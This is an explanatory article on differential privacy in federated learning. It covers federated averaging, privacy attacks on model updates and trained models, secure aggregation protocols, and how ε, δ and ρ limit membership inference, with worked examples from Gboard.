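# Differential privacy in federated learning: protecting individuals in released models

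## Federated training and the two places where it can leak

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations that hold it. Each participant, or client, does some of the training itself and sends only the result to a central server, which merges the results into a better model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the technique in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted phones to improve a shared model without uploading the messages and photographs stored on them. Apple and Meta also run production systems of this kind, according to *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024). Hospitals have tried the technique on patient records that they cannot pool.

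In federated training, the raw data stays with each client, but both the clients' contributions and the finished model carry information about it. Anyone who obtains either one can try to infer the data behind it. Encrypting the contributions helps protect them but does not prevent leaks from the finished model.

### One round of federated averaging

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, suggests the next word as its user types. After "I love you" it may offer "and", "too" or "so much". The suggestions come from a neural network, which is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. To train the network, a computer takes a phrase that somebody typed, has the network assign a probability to every word in its dictionary, and looks up the probability of the word that actually came next. The lower that probability, the higher the loss, which is the measure of error. The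 gradient of the loss records, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. One training step moves every parameter a small distance the other way:

w ← w − η∇ℓ(w)

Here w stands for the parameters, ℓ for the loss and η for the step size. Many thousands of these steps turn random guesses into useful predictions. Nobody has to label the data, since the next word the user typed is the right answer.

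Federated averaging, the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues proposed, spreads these steps over many machines and proceeds in rounds. One round goes like this:

1. The server picks a cohort of phones that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, and sends them the current model.
2. Each phone runs gradient steps on the text stored on it, and ends up with its own altered copy of the model.
3. Each phone sends back the altered copy, or the difference between it and the model it received. That difference is the phone's update.
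4. The server averages the copies and weights each by the amount of text behind it: new model = Σₖ (nₖ/n) wₖ, where wₖ is phone k's copy, nₖ the number of examples on that phone and n the total for the cohort.

If one phone holds 300 sentences and another 100, the first counts for three quarters of the average. The server then starts the next round with the new model.

*Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018) describes an early Gboard model with 1.4 million parameters. Each training round needed updates from 100 to 500 phones, and the average phone held about 400 sentences. Training took 3,000 rounds over four or five days, by which time 1.5 million phones had processed 600 million sentences. On text held on users' phones, the network's top suggestion was the right word 15.8% of the time, against 15.0% for the same network trained on a server with logged snippets.

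When each client takes a single gradient step, averaging their models gives the same result as averaging their gradients, which amounts to ordinary training on everyone's data at once. McMahan and colleagues wanted phones to take many steps between uploads because upload bandwidth was scarce, and in their experiments this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. But the models drift apart over those steps, so it is not obvious that averaging them should work. McMahan's team tested this by training pairs of networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The average performed badly when the two networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same ones, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network. Every round therefore has to begin from a common model, which the server must send to the whole cohort, and this matters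 a good deal for privacy.

### Millions of phones, or a few institutions

Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, distinguish cross-device training, where the clients are phones or other devices, from cross-silo training, where they are institutions such as hospitals or banks. A cross-device system draws on a population of a million to ten billion devices and picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 of them for each round. The server keeps no identifier for any device, at least 5% of the selected devices are expected to drop out midway through the round, and each device will probably take part at most once in a training run. A cross-silo system typically has between two and a hundred clients. They are nearly always online, the server can identify each one, and each can take part in every round.

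Institutions sometimes hold different facts about the same people, as a bank and a shop in one town do. Training on their combined data needs a different procedure, because federated averaging assumes that every client holds the same kind of record about different people.

A hospital that joins every round sees every version of the model, while a phone that joins once sees only one. Small federations have a further weakness, because with only two members, either can subtract its own share from the average to recover the other's update. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) describes a federation of this size, a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital.

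### Leaks through the updates

An update is a list of a million or more small numbers, but it can still reveal information about a person, as McMahan and colleagues warned in a footnote. If a simple text model treats a message as an unordered collection of words, the non-zero entries in the gradient show exactly which words the user typed.

In reconstruction from updates, the attacker recovers a client's training examples from the parameter changes that the client computed from them. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, carried out this attack on the next-word network they had extracted from the Gboard app. The network's last layer has one adjustable value for each of 9,502 dictionary words. Local training raises the values for words the user typed and lowers the others, so an attacker who compares the model before and after training can identify the typed words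 by which values rose. When Suliman and Leith trained the network on the sentence "learning online is not so private", only the values for those six words rose.

They used the altered model to put the words in order. They started a sentence with one recovered word, used the model to find the most likely next word among the other recovered words, and repeated this until they had a full sentence. Then they kept the sentences to which the altered model assigned a much higher probability than the old model did. Word recovery stayed accurate for sets of 16 to 256 text messages. Sentence recovery worked best when the phone had trained on its text for at least 50 passes, though it sometimes worked after one. The pair simulated the phones with a public collection of messages rather than intercepting real updates, but the simulation used only information that a real server would have.

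Pictures are harder to recover from an update. The usual method, gradient inversion, starts with a guess at the image, computes the update it would have produced, and adjusts the guess until the two updates match. Early researchers recovered near-perfect images from small networks. Valadi and colleagues tried the method on modern image classifiers and object detectors and found recovery improbable even when the client had trained on a single picture. All three detectors resisted the attack under normal training, but one became vulnerable when clients trained with the network in the mode meant for making predictions. They assume that the server follows the rules and that the attacker has no image generator trained on similar pictures, and they leave open whether the result holds for other kinds of data. Suliman and Leith give a reason to expect text to leak more: a next-word model's correct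 outputs are the user's own words, whereas an image classifier's correct output is only a label.

Sweden's privacy regulator had less evidence than this when it assessed the heart-failure pilot. It concluded that the model weights might contain sensitive information that another participant could reconstruct, and the project ended. The pilot used tables of patient data, which neither study covers.

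### Leaks through the model

Even if nobody ever sees an individual update, the model still goes out to many people. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which each new cohort downloads the latest model, authorised engineers can open it after any round, and Gboard's users receive the final version.

Neural networks sometimes memorise parts of their training data, and an attacker can exploit this in two ways. In training-text extraction, the attacker gets a model to produce passages it memorised. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) cites work by Carlini and others, who extracted social security numbers from language models. A keyboard model could similarly suggest one person's often-typed address on a stranger's phone. In membership inference, the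 attacker already has a record and only wants to know whether it was in the training data. A common method is to check whether the model handles that record suspiciously well. Membership can itself be sensitive, and *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a cancer model, where knowing that someone's record was used in training may reveal that the person has cancer.

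The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) produced a joint series on these problems. CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) distinguishes input privacy from output privacy. A technique gives input privacy if it stops an adversary from learning anything about the inputs to the system, which here are the updates. It gives output privacy if it stops an adversary from learning anything about the training data from the trained model. Plain federated averaging gives no input privacy because the server receives every update separately, as NIST's *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* points out. It gives no output privacy either, because nothing in the procedure limits what the network memorises.

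Federated learning produces a series of models, and the difference between consecutive models is the cohort's average update. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an ordinary client can use this difference in an attack. The client works out the average gradient from the models before and after a round, then subtracts its own share. It lists the words and word fragments that left a trace in the remainder, combines them into candidate sentences, and computes the gradient each candidate would have produced. If a candidate's gradient fits the remainder, another client trained on that sentence. The client then subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences, which makes fainter ones detectable, and repeats the search.

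With four other clients holding 32 short film-review sentences each, the attack recovered 100 of the 128 word for word and produced no false ones. With 512 sentences in the average, it recovered 41% to 43% of them, and the share falls towards zero as the average covers more text. A Gboard round in 2018 covered at least about 40,000 sentences, and a phone would normally have to be in two successive cohorts to receive both models. The attack also works fully on only one family of network designs. It is therefore a greater concern for a few law firms or hospitals that fine-tune a language model together than for keyboard users. When Shrikanth and colleagues added random noise to the shared gradient, recovery dropped to zero at every noise level they tried.

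### Who can reach what

An eavesdropper on the network could read updates and models in transit if they were unencrypted. Gboard sends them over secured connections, which is standard practice and protects against eavesdroppers, but not against whoever receives them.

Data can also leak at the server. Daly and colleagues call a server honest-but-curious if it follows the protocol but may store and analyse everything it receives, including every update and every version of the model. In 2023, Google relied partly on organisational measures to address this. Zhang and colleagues report that its service kept no log of individual updates and gave nobody access to them, but users had to trust that this was true. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, reduces the trust required.

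A malicious server breaks the protocol, for instance by sending clients an altered model with an extra layer from which it can later calculate their data directly. Clients can sometimes detect such tampering, and the server can also be made to prove what it is doing. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newer system for Gboard, which relies on trusted execution environments. These are hardware-isolated parts of a server that keep data from the operator and can prove which program they run. Outsiders can now check the system's privacy guarantees.

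Another client receives only the model in the rounds it joins, not anyone else's update. It can still test that model for membership or attempt the subtraction attack, and a dishonest client can send back deliberately distorted updates that make membership easier to detect. Bai and colleagues note that such insiders know more than the usual attacker on a published model because they can watch successive versions during training.

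Later users of the model are by far the largest group. Most of them can only type and look at the suggestions, but someone with full control of a phone can extract the network from the app and examine every parameter, as Suliman and Leith did. The main defence against both later users and other clients is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the trained model.

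| Attacker | What the attacker can reach | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropper | Updates and models in transit | Encrypted connections |
| Honest-but-curious server | Every update and every round's model | Secure aggregation for single updates; differential privacy for their sum |
| Malicious server | The same, plus control over what clients receive | Noise that each client adds before sending; trusted execution environments |
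| Another client | The model in each round it joins, and sometimes the cohort's average update | Differential privacy for every round's model |
| Later user | The final model; for engineers, earlier versions too | Differential privacy |

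## What encrypted aggregation hides and what it leaves exposed

Encrypted connections keep eavesdroppers out, but the server holds the key and can read all the updates it receives.

A server can compute an average without reading the individual updates, though. It needs only the sum of the clients' updates, each multiplied by the number of examples behind it, and the total number of examples. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues designed a secure aggregation protocol that gives the server only these two totals (*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, 2016).

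### Masks that cancel in the sum

Suppose the updates from three clients, A, B and C, are the single whole numbers 7, 12 and 5. The server should learn only their sum, 24. Arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 106 becomes 6 and −39 becomes 61.

Each pair of clients agrees on a random number from 0 to 99 that the server does not know. A and B pick 38, A and C pick 61, and B and C pick 83. Within each pair, the client whose letter comes first adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it.

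| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | + 38 + 61 | 6 |
| B | 12 | − 38 + 83 | 57 |
| C | 5 | − 61 − 83 | 61 |

The server adds 6, 57 and 61 and gets 124, which wraps round to 24. The masks cancel because each one was added once and subtracted once. The server can't learn anything about A's update from the 6 alone, because every possible update has an equally likely pair of masks that would have turned it into 6.

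A real update has a million entries or more, and each needs its own mask. The clients first round every entry to a whole number, which loses almost no accuracy if the numbers wrap round at about four billion or higher, according to *DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026). Sending full masks between every pair of clients would take far too much data, so each pair shares only a short secret and both sides run the same random-number generator from it to generate the mask.

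Phones cannot contact each other directly, so they agree on these secrets through the server. Each phone keeps a private key and publishes a matching public one. Phone A combines its private key with phone B's public key, B combines its private key with A's public key, and both get the same secret. The server has only the public keys, so it cannot work out the secret. With 1,024 phones and about a million parameters, each phone sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without the protocol.

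The key exchange is a weak point because a dishonest server could give A one of the server's own public keys and claim it was B's, and the phones cannot independently check. Bonawitz and colleagues accept this risk, partly because the code for this step is small enough for outsiders to audit.

### When a client drops out

Phones often lose their connection. If C drops out after agreeing on its masks, the server adds 6 and 57 and gets 63 instead of 19, because the masks that A and B share with C remain in the sum.

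The protocol prepares for this with secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that a set number of pieces is enough to recover it and any fewer reveal nothing. If that number is two, the secret can be the height at which a random straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each piece is a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line, but a single point is consistent with every possible height. Before anyone sends an update, each client splits its private key this way and distributes the pieces. If C drops out, A and B give the server their pieces of C's key. The server rebuilds the key, recomputes the 61 and the 83, and subtracts them from 63 to get −81, which wraps round to 19.

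But if C is only slow, and its 61 arrives after the server has rebuilt C's key, the server can undo both masks and read C's update: 61 + 61 + 83 = 205, which wraps round to 5. To prevent this, each client also adds a private mask, which it splits into pieces in the same way. If C's private mask is 72, its late message is 33, and undoing the shared masks gives 77 instead of 5. The other clients will release pieces of a client's key if it dropped out or pieces of its private mask if it finished, but never both. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) applies the same rule to training on recordings of brain activity.

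The number of pieces needed depends on how much the clients trust the server. If the server follows the rules, more than half of the clients must cooperate. Bonawitz and colleagues raise the threshold to two thirds if the server may lie about who dropped out, and to four fifths if it can also read some clients' memory.

Rebuilding masks is slow when the cohort is large, and *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies it as a major bottleneck. In the original design, every client exchanges keys and pieces with every other, so the number of messages grows with the square of the cohort size. Later protocols connect each client to only a few neighbours, or give part of the work to a small committee of clients. In Mehmood and colleagues' protocol, each client splits the update itself among such a committee, and the members add up the pieces they hold. They estimate that this is 4.6 times as fast as the previous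 best protocol for 100,000 clients with 100,000 parameters.

Homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, achieves the same result. Every client encrypts its update with the same public key, and the server adds the encrypted updates to get an encrypted total. The server must not hold the decryption key, because it could then decrypt each client's update as well as the total. As NIST explains, a federation can give the key to an extra party that decrypts only totals and does not collude with the server, or it can split the key among the clients.

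### Why hiding the computation does not protect the result

All these methods let the server see the sum, and everyone who receives the model sees how the sum changed it. The argument that this is a problem has three premises.

1. *A secure computation hides everything except its output.* Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, write the guarantee as I(masked updates; updates | sum) = 0. I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and the bar means "for someone who already knows". So a server that knows the sum learns nothing more from the masked updates. The guarantee does not cover what the server learns from the sum.

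2. *The output depends on the data.* If C's update had been 9 instead of 5, the total would have been 28. A model that came out the same whatever its clients held would have learned nothing from them.

3. *An output can identify a contributor.* If A and B compare notes, they can subtract 19 from 24 and get C's update exactly. Sometimes nobody needs to collude. A text model's update can show which words a client typed, and Bonawitz and colleagues point out that the sum still shows that one or more clients in the cohort typed a given word, though not which clients. That is harmless for "and", but if the word is a rare surname or the name of a small street, there may be only one plausible person.

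Hiding the computation therefore does not protect people from its output. Even if a perfectly trustworthy machine trained the model, published it and destroyed everything else, the parameters would be the same as those from ordinary averaging, apart from rounding, and would still contain anything the model had memorised. NIST notes that trained models are vulnerable "even when the training process is completely protected".

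The first premise is close to a definition, and the second is hard to deny for any useful model. The third is only that an output *can* identify somebody, and the main objection is that this will rarely happen in a large cohort.

### Is the crowd noise enough?

One objection to adding noise is that each client's update is already hidden among hundreds of others. On this view, the other updates vary unpredictably, so they already act as noise to the server, and adding more would only damage the model.

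Elkordy and colleagues give the best evidence for this. They derived an upper limit on how many bits the sum reveals about one client's update in one round:

leakage ≤ C·d\*/((N − 1)B) + (d\*/2)·log(N/(N − 1))

Here N is the number of clients, B the number of examples each one trains on, C a constant, and d\* the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary. Both terms shrink roughly in proportion to 1/N, so doubling the number of clients roughly halves the limit. The proof assumes that each client takes one gradient step and that all clients draw their data from the same source, but the team saw the same trend in experiments with several local steps and uneven data.

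They then estimated the leakage for small image classifiers. With more than 20 clients taking one training step each, a round revealed less than 5% of the information in a client's batch of colour pictures. When clients trained on all their data before reporting, it revealed less than 0.1%. Adding noise seemed less worthwhile. With 1,000 clients, heavy noise reduced the leakage only from 0.046% to 0.034%, and even lighter noise left the classifier less than 50% accurate.

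But a small percentage of a client's data can still be a lot. In the 0.1% case each client held 1,000 pictures, so 0.1% equals the information in one picture. The average doesn't show whether the leaked information is spread thinly over all 1,000 pictures or describes one of them in full. Leakage also grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Elkordy and colleagues constructed an example in which summing the updates completely fails to hide part of one client's update. Four clients send updates, and three of them have zeros in the last quarter of their entries. The sum therefore reveals the fourth client's entries in that quarter exactly, however large the other three updates are elsewhere. The team argues that such alignment is very unlikely in real training. That may well be true for most clients, but it does not help the client with the most to lose, whose data is unlike everyone else's.

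Differential privacy is a worst-case guarantee, so it has to hold for that client too. In *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition*, Zhang and Psounis (2024) proved that a sum of updates can meet this standard without added noise only if changing one example never produces a gradient outside the space spanned by the other gradients in the round. If the other gradients all lie in a plane, for instance, a new gradient that points out of the plane moves the sum out of it too, and the server can tell that something changed.

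A large network almost never meets this condition, because it has more parameters than the round has examples. In Gboard's smallest early rounds, the gradients, one per sentence, could span at most about 40,000 of the model's 1.4 million dimensions. A malicious server can make this worse by sending clients different models, which pushes their updates into separate directions.

Zhang and Psounis also show that the sum satisfies differential privacy if the randomness from the other clients follows a bell curve and spreads in every direction. The guarantee gets stronger as clients join. It can also hold for large networks, provided that all the gradients stay within the same small set of directions. Checking this would require inspecting each client's gradients, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

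### Guessing between two updates

*Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman et al., 2024) tests whether the other clients' updates in a sum hide an individual client's update. In the test, the server sees the exact sum for a single round, knows that one client sent one of two possible updates, and has to guess which.

In one experiment, researchers split census records among 100 simulated clients, of which 60, 70 or 90 took part in the round. The server knew the starting model, so it could simulate clients of its own and learn how their updates typically vary. From 5,000 simulated updates, the researchers picked the two easiest to tell apart. To guess which of the two a client had sent, the server subtracted each from the sum and checked which remainder looked more typical of the other clients' combined updates. Over 5,000 trials for each starting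 model, it could keep the rate of mistaking either update for the other to about one in 200. Going from 60 clients to 90 protected them only slightly better. This network had 210 parameters. The server did better still on a network with 7,850 parameters that learned to read handwritten digits.

The experiment shows that summing a client's update with others gives no worst-case protection, even in the first round, when the server has the least information. It does not show that a server can reconstruct an arbitrary client's data from the sum, because the team deliberately chose the most distinguishable pair, and a real server would rarely have narrowed the possibilities to two.

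The crowd fails because an update has so many entries. Suppose that no entry is typically larger than r and that n other clients take part. In any one entry, the two candidates differ by at most 2r, while the sum of the other updates varies by about r√n. With 100 other clients the difference is a fifth of the usual variation, so a single entry is almost worthless as a clue. But the server has d entries, and when they vary independently the combined evidence grows with √d. Ngo and colleagues show that for the worst pair of updates the separation Δ, measured in standard deviations of the crowd's variation, satisfies

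Δ ≥ 2√(d/n)

With 100 other clients and 10,000 parameters, Δ is at least 20, and the server is practically never wrong. An early Gboard round with 500 phones gives a Δ of at least about 106. Reducing Δ to 1 would take 5.6 million phones in one round, and the server would still guess correctly about 69% of the time. These figures are for the two most different updates that the size limit allows, and updates from two ordinary phones would differ much less. Aggregating the model in smaller chunks does not help, because the server can combine the evidence from all the chunks.

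Elkordy and colleagues' limit contains nearly the same ratio, since its second term is roughly d\*/2N. They are more hopeful because d\* can be far smaller than the number of parameters when gradients vary in only a few directions. But then Zhang and Psounis's problem returns, because a client whose gradient points in any other direction stands out. Updates that vary in many directions make such a client less conspicuous but give the server more information to combine.

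### Many rounds and small sites

Clients who take part repeatedly are easier to single out. Suppose the server learns over three rounds that the updates from clients A and B sum to 19, those from B and C to 17, and those from A and C to 12. It can work out that A's update is 7, B's is 12 and C's is 5. Real updates change from round to round, so the solution is only approximate. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, get round this by solving for a few summary features of each client's update that indicate whether a particular record was in its training data. The server needs only the sums and a list of who took part in each round. It follows the protocol throughout, so clients cannot detect the attack.

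Phones that join a training run once are much safer from this than a group of hospitals that takes part for months, because each phone gives the server only one equation. *United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many defences fail against attackers who follow a record through successive versions of the model, because those defences were designed to protect only one version.

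Small groups are also exposed when a site publishes a summary of its own data. Faes, van den Berg and Amir Haeri (2026) measured this exposure in *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data*, using blood samples from 261 people, 162 of whom had lupus. Each site reduced its donors' data to ten patterns of gene activity across 11 types of immune cell, and a coordinator merged the sites' patterns into a common set. The method is a matrix calculation rather than a neural network, but it raises the same privacy question.

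Their membership-inference attack measures how much of a person's gene profile the released patterns fail to reproduce, since the patterns tend to fit the donors they came from better than anyone else. The usual score for such an attack is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen donor as more likely to be a member than a randomly chosen outsider. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that every donor ranks above every outsider.

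A coordinator reached an AUC of 0.906 when it saw each site's patterns separately, and 0.609 when it saw only the merged patterns, as under secure aggregation. That is a large improvement in privacy, although the researchers modelled the aggregation instead of running the cryptography. The remaining leakage comes from the output itself, and they describe 0.609 as the result of one standard attack, not an upper limit. An average over all donors can also hide a few who are much easier to recognise.

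Patterns from individual sites leaked more as the sites got smaller, with the AUC rising from 0.61 at 130 donors per site to 0.98 at 20. A site with 130 donors leaked about as much as the merged result, which suggests that donors' protection comes from the number of people in a summary. Secure aggregation helps by preventing anyone from seeing a summary of only 20 donors.

Encrypted aggregation does not limit what the merged patterns reveal. A classifier given donors' scores on those patterns could predict their self-reported ancestry with an AUC of 0.81 and their sex with an AUC of 0.65. Faes and colleagues wanted to add differential privacy, but with only a few hundred donors, the noise obscured the patterns at every useful setting. They expect it to become practical with around a thousand donors.

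## What differential privacy guarantees about a released model

Secure aggregation did not change the merged gene patterns in Faes and colleagues' study, so it could not reduce what those patterns revealed about the donors. Differential privacy changes the output itself. The training procedure must be random enough, usually through added noise, that its result would have been almost as likely without any one person's data. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2013) describe this as the data holder's promise that using a person's data in a study will not affect that person, whatever other information is available. The promise is approximate, and two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), set how far the procedure may fall short of it.

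### The definition

Let M be a randomised algorithm that takes a dataset and produces an output. In federated training, the dataset is everything the clients hold, and the output is every version of the model that somebody outside the protected computation sees. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one individual's data, and for every set S of possible outputs,

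P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

For any set of possible outputs, the probability that the algorithm produces one of them with a given person's data is at most e^ε times the probability without that data, plus δ. The bound also holds with D and D′ swapped, so leaving someone out cannot make any outcome much more likely either. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 when ε = 0.1, 2.7 when ε = 1, and 22,026 when ε = 10. Anyone who claims the guarantee has to state what counts as one individual's data, such as a single sentence or all the data from one phone or hospital.

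The set S can contain whatever outcomes a person fears. For example, it could contain all the keyboard models that complete "Anna Berg lives at" with Anna's real address. If training without her phone has a one-in-a-million chance of producing such a model and ε is 1, training with her phone raises that chance to at most 2.7 in a million, plus δ. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) gives the example of an insurer that consults a database before deciding whether to cover somebody. The insurer's decision depends on the output, so if a person's data can't make any output much more likely, it can't make a refusal much more likely either.

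The secure aggregation example shows why the output has to be random. The three clients' updates were 7, 12 and 5, so the total was 24. Without client B it would have been 12. A server that publishes exact totals produces 24 with probability 1 if B takes part and 0 if B does not, so the inequality becomes 1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ. That holds only if δ is 1, and every procedure satisfies the inequality when δ is 1. The same argument rules out every procedure that gives a fixed output for each dataset, unless that output is the same for all datasets.

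Now suppose that no client may contribute more than 12, and that before publishing, the server adds random noise from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 24. The server publishes 30. The noise was 6 if B took part and 18 if B did not. Noise of 6 is only 1.28 times as likely as noise of 18, so the published figure is weak evidence about whether B took part.

B's protection comes from the range of other figures the server might have published and how likely each one was, not from the figure 30 itself. A server that published exact totals could also arrive at 30 from other data, and it would give its clients no protection. Similarly, two companies could in principle release models with identical parameters, one from noised training and one from plain averaging, and only the company that added noise could claim differential privacy. Inspecting a finished model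 therefore cannot establish the guarantee. An attack that succeeds too often can refute it, but the proof has to come from the training code and the noise it used.

### What δ is for

The δ term allows rare outcomes to exceed the e^ε limit. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (Bun and Steinke, 2016) describes δ as essentially a limit on the probability that a person's privacy loss exceeds ε.

Developers set δ well below one divided by the number of people in the data. Otherwise, the definition would allow, for example, an algorithm that picks one of a million phones at random and publishes everything on it. Each phone affects the output with a probability of one in a million, so this algorithm satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001, even though it exposes somebody every time.

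Google uses δ = 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion, for its Gboard models. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) estimates that between 0.8 million and 16.6 million phones were available to train each next-word model. Even with 16.6 million phones, an algorithm that published each person's data outright with probability δ would expose anyone at all in only about one training run in 600. With Gaussian noise, protection instead weakens gradually as the outputs become more extreme.

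### Zero-concentrated differential privacy

How much an output y gives away about one person is its privacy loss:

Z = ln( P[M(D) = y] / P[M(D′) = y] )

The published total of 30 has a loss of ln 1.28, or 0.25. A total of 78 would have a loss of 1.25, but the noise would have to reach 54, which happens only about 1.2% of the time. The loss grows without limit as the total rises, so Gaussian noise cannot satisfy the definition with δ = 0, however large ε is.

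The loss does follow a simple pattern, though, because under Gaussian noise it is itself spread along a bell curve. Bun and Steinke built a variant of the definition around this, called zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, which needs only one number, ρ (rho). An algorithm satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for every two datasets that differ in one individual's data and every number α above 1,

E[e^((α−1)Z)] ≤ e^((α−1)αρ)

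E is the average over the algorithm's random choices. A larger α gives more weight to the outputs with the biggest losses, so an algorithm that meets the condition for every α rarely produces a big loss. Roughly, large losses are no more likely than they would be under a bell curve with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. When Gaussian noise is added to a total, ρ = Δ²/(2σ²), where Δ is the most that one individual can change the total and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. In the example, ρ = 12²/(2 × 24²) = 0.125.

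The conversion to ε takes two steps. Bun and Steinke show that the loss exceeds ρ + λ with a probability of at most e^(−λ²/4ρ). If this probability is to equal δ, then λ has to be 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), which gives

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

A single value of ρ gives an ε for every choice of δ. Daly and colleagues report ρ = 0.215 for an English Gboard model trained on Google's newer system, and ρ = 0.641 for the production model they compared it with, after adjusting for the same noise method. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the formula gives an ε of about 4.7 for the newer model and 8.3 for the production one. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the production model's ε would be 6.1 with no change to its training.

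This makes published values of ε easy to misread. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues point out in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) that an algorithm with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The formula also slightly overstates ε. For a Spanish Gboard model for Mexico with ρ = 1.39, it gives ε = 12.7 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, while *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) lists 11.58.

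### The limit on membership inference

Whatever rule an attacker uses for membership inference, it sorts all possible models into those that prompt the answer "yes, this person took part" and those that prompt "no". Let S be the "yes" models. The probability of landing in S when the person took part is the attack's true-positive rate, and the probability of landing there when the person did not is its false-positive rate. The definition then becomes

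true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, proved that, conversely, an algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if no rule can beat the limit for any pair of neighbouring datasets, in either direction. The guarantee is therefore equivalent to this limit on membership inference.

If an attacker accepts a 1% false-positive rate, wrongly naming one outsider in a hundred, then with ε = 1 the attack can detect at most about 2.7% of the people who took part. This limit reaches 100% at about ε = 4.6. At ε = 10 it is 22,026%, so it no longer constrains the attack. Swapping D and D′ in the definition gives a second inequality that still applies at ε = 10, but it only limits detection to about 99.996%.

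The bounds calculated from a single pair of ε and δ are much higher than the real limits on how many participants an attacker could detect in the two Gboard models. They allow detection of up to 99.1% of the newer model's participants and 99.98% of the production model's, which would mean almost no protection. They are this high because a single pair describes one point on a curve, and the bounds must cover every algorithm that shares that point, including some that are far worse than Gaussian noise.

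The exact limit for Gaussian noise follows from the strongest possible attacker. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, assume that this attacker knows the algorithm, the target's data and everyone else's data. The attacker can then subtract everyone else's contribution from the output, leaving only noise if the target stayed out, or noise plus the target's contribution if the target took part. The two possible results follow bell curves of the same width, with centres at most Δ/σ = √(2ρ) standard deviations apart.

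The attacker's best rule is to answer "yes" when the remainder lies above some threshold. For a 1% false-positive rate, the threshold has to be 2.33 standard deviations above the centre of the non-participant's curve. It is then 2.33 − √(2ρ) above the centre of the participant's curve, and the true-positive rate is the share of that curve beyond it. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, give the general form:

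true-positive rate ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + √(2ρ))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For the newer Gboard model, √(2 × 0.215) is 0.656, so the threshold is 1.67 standard deviations above the participant's centre, and 4.7% of the curve lies beyond it. For the production model, √(2 × 0.641) is 1.132, so the threshold is 1.19 standard deviations above the centre, and the limit is 11.6%.

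| Output | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | Detection limit from ε and δ | Detection limit for Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noised total of three clients | 0.125 | 3.5 | 34% | 3.4% |
| Gboard English, newer system | 0.215 | 4.7 | 99.1% | 4.7% |
| Gboard English, production | 0.641 | 8.3 | 99.98% | 11.6% |
| Gboard Spanish, Mexico | 1.39 | 12.7 | above 99.99% | 25% |

*The detection limits are for a 1% false-positive rate, and the ε values come from the conversion formula.*

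The figures in the last column hold only because the noise is Gaussian, and they don't follow from ρ alone. Gomez and colleagues found a similar gap for an image classifier. At a 10% false-positive rate, the true limit was 61%, while the limit calculated from the (ε, δ) pair with δ = 10⁻⁵ was 99.95%. They want developers to report μ, the separation between the two bell curves, instead of ε. For readers used to ε, Kulynych and Honkela suggest a cautious conversion in which a separation of μ gives about as much protection as ε = 5μ with δ = 0. The newer Gboard model would then have an ε of about 3.3.

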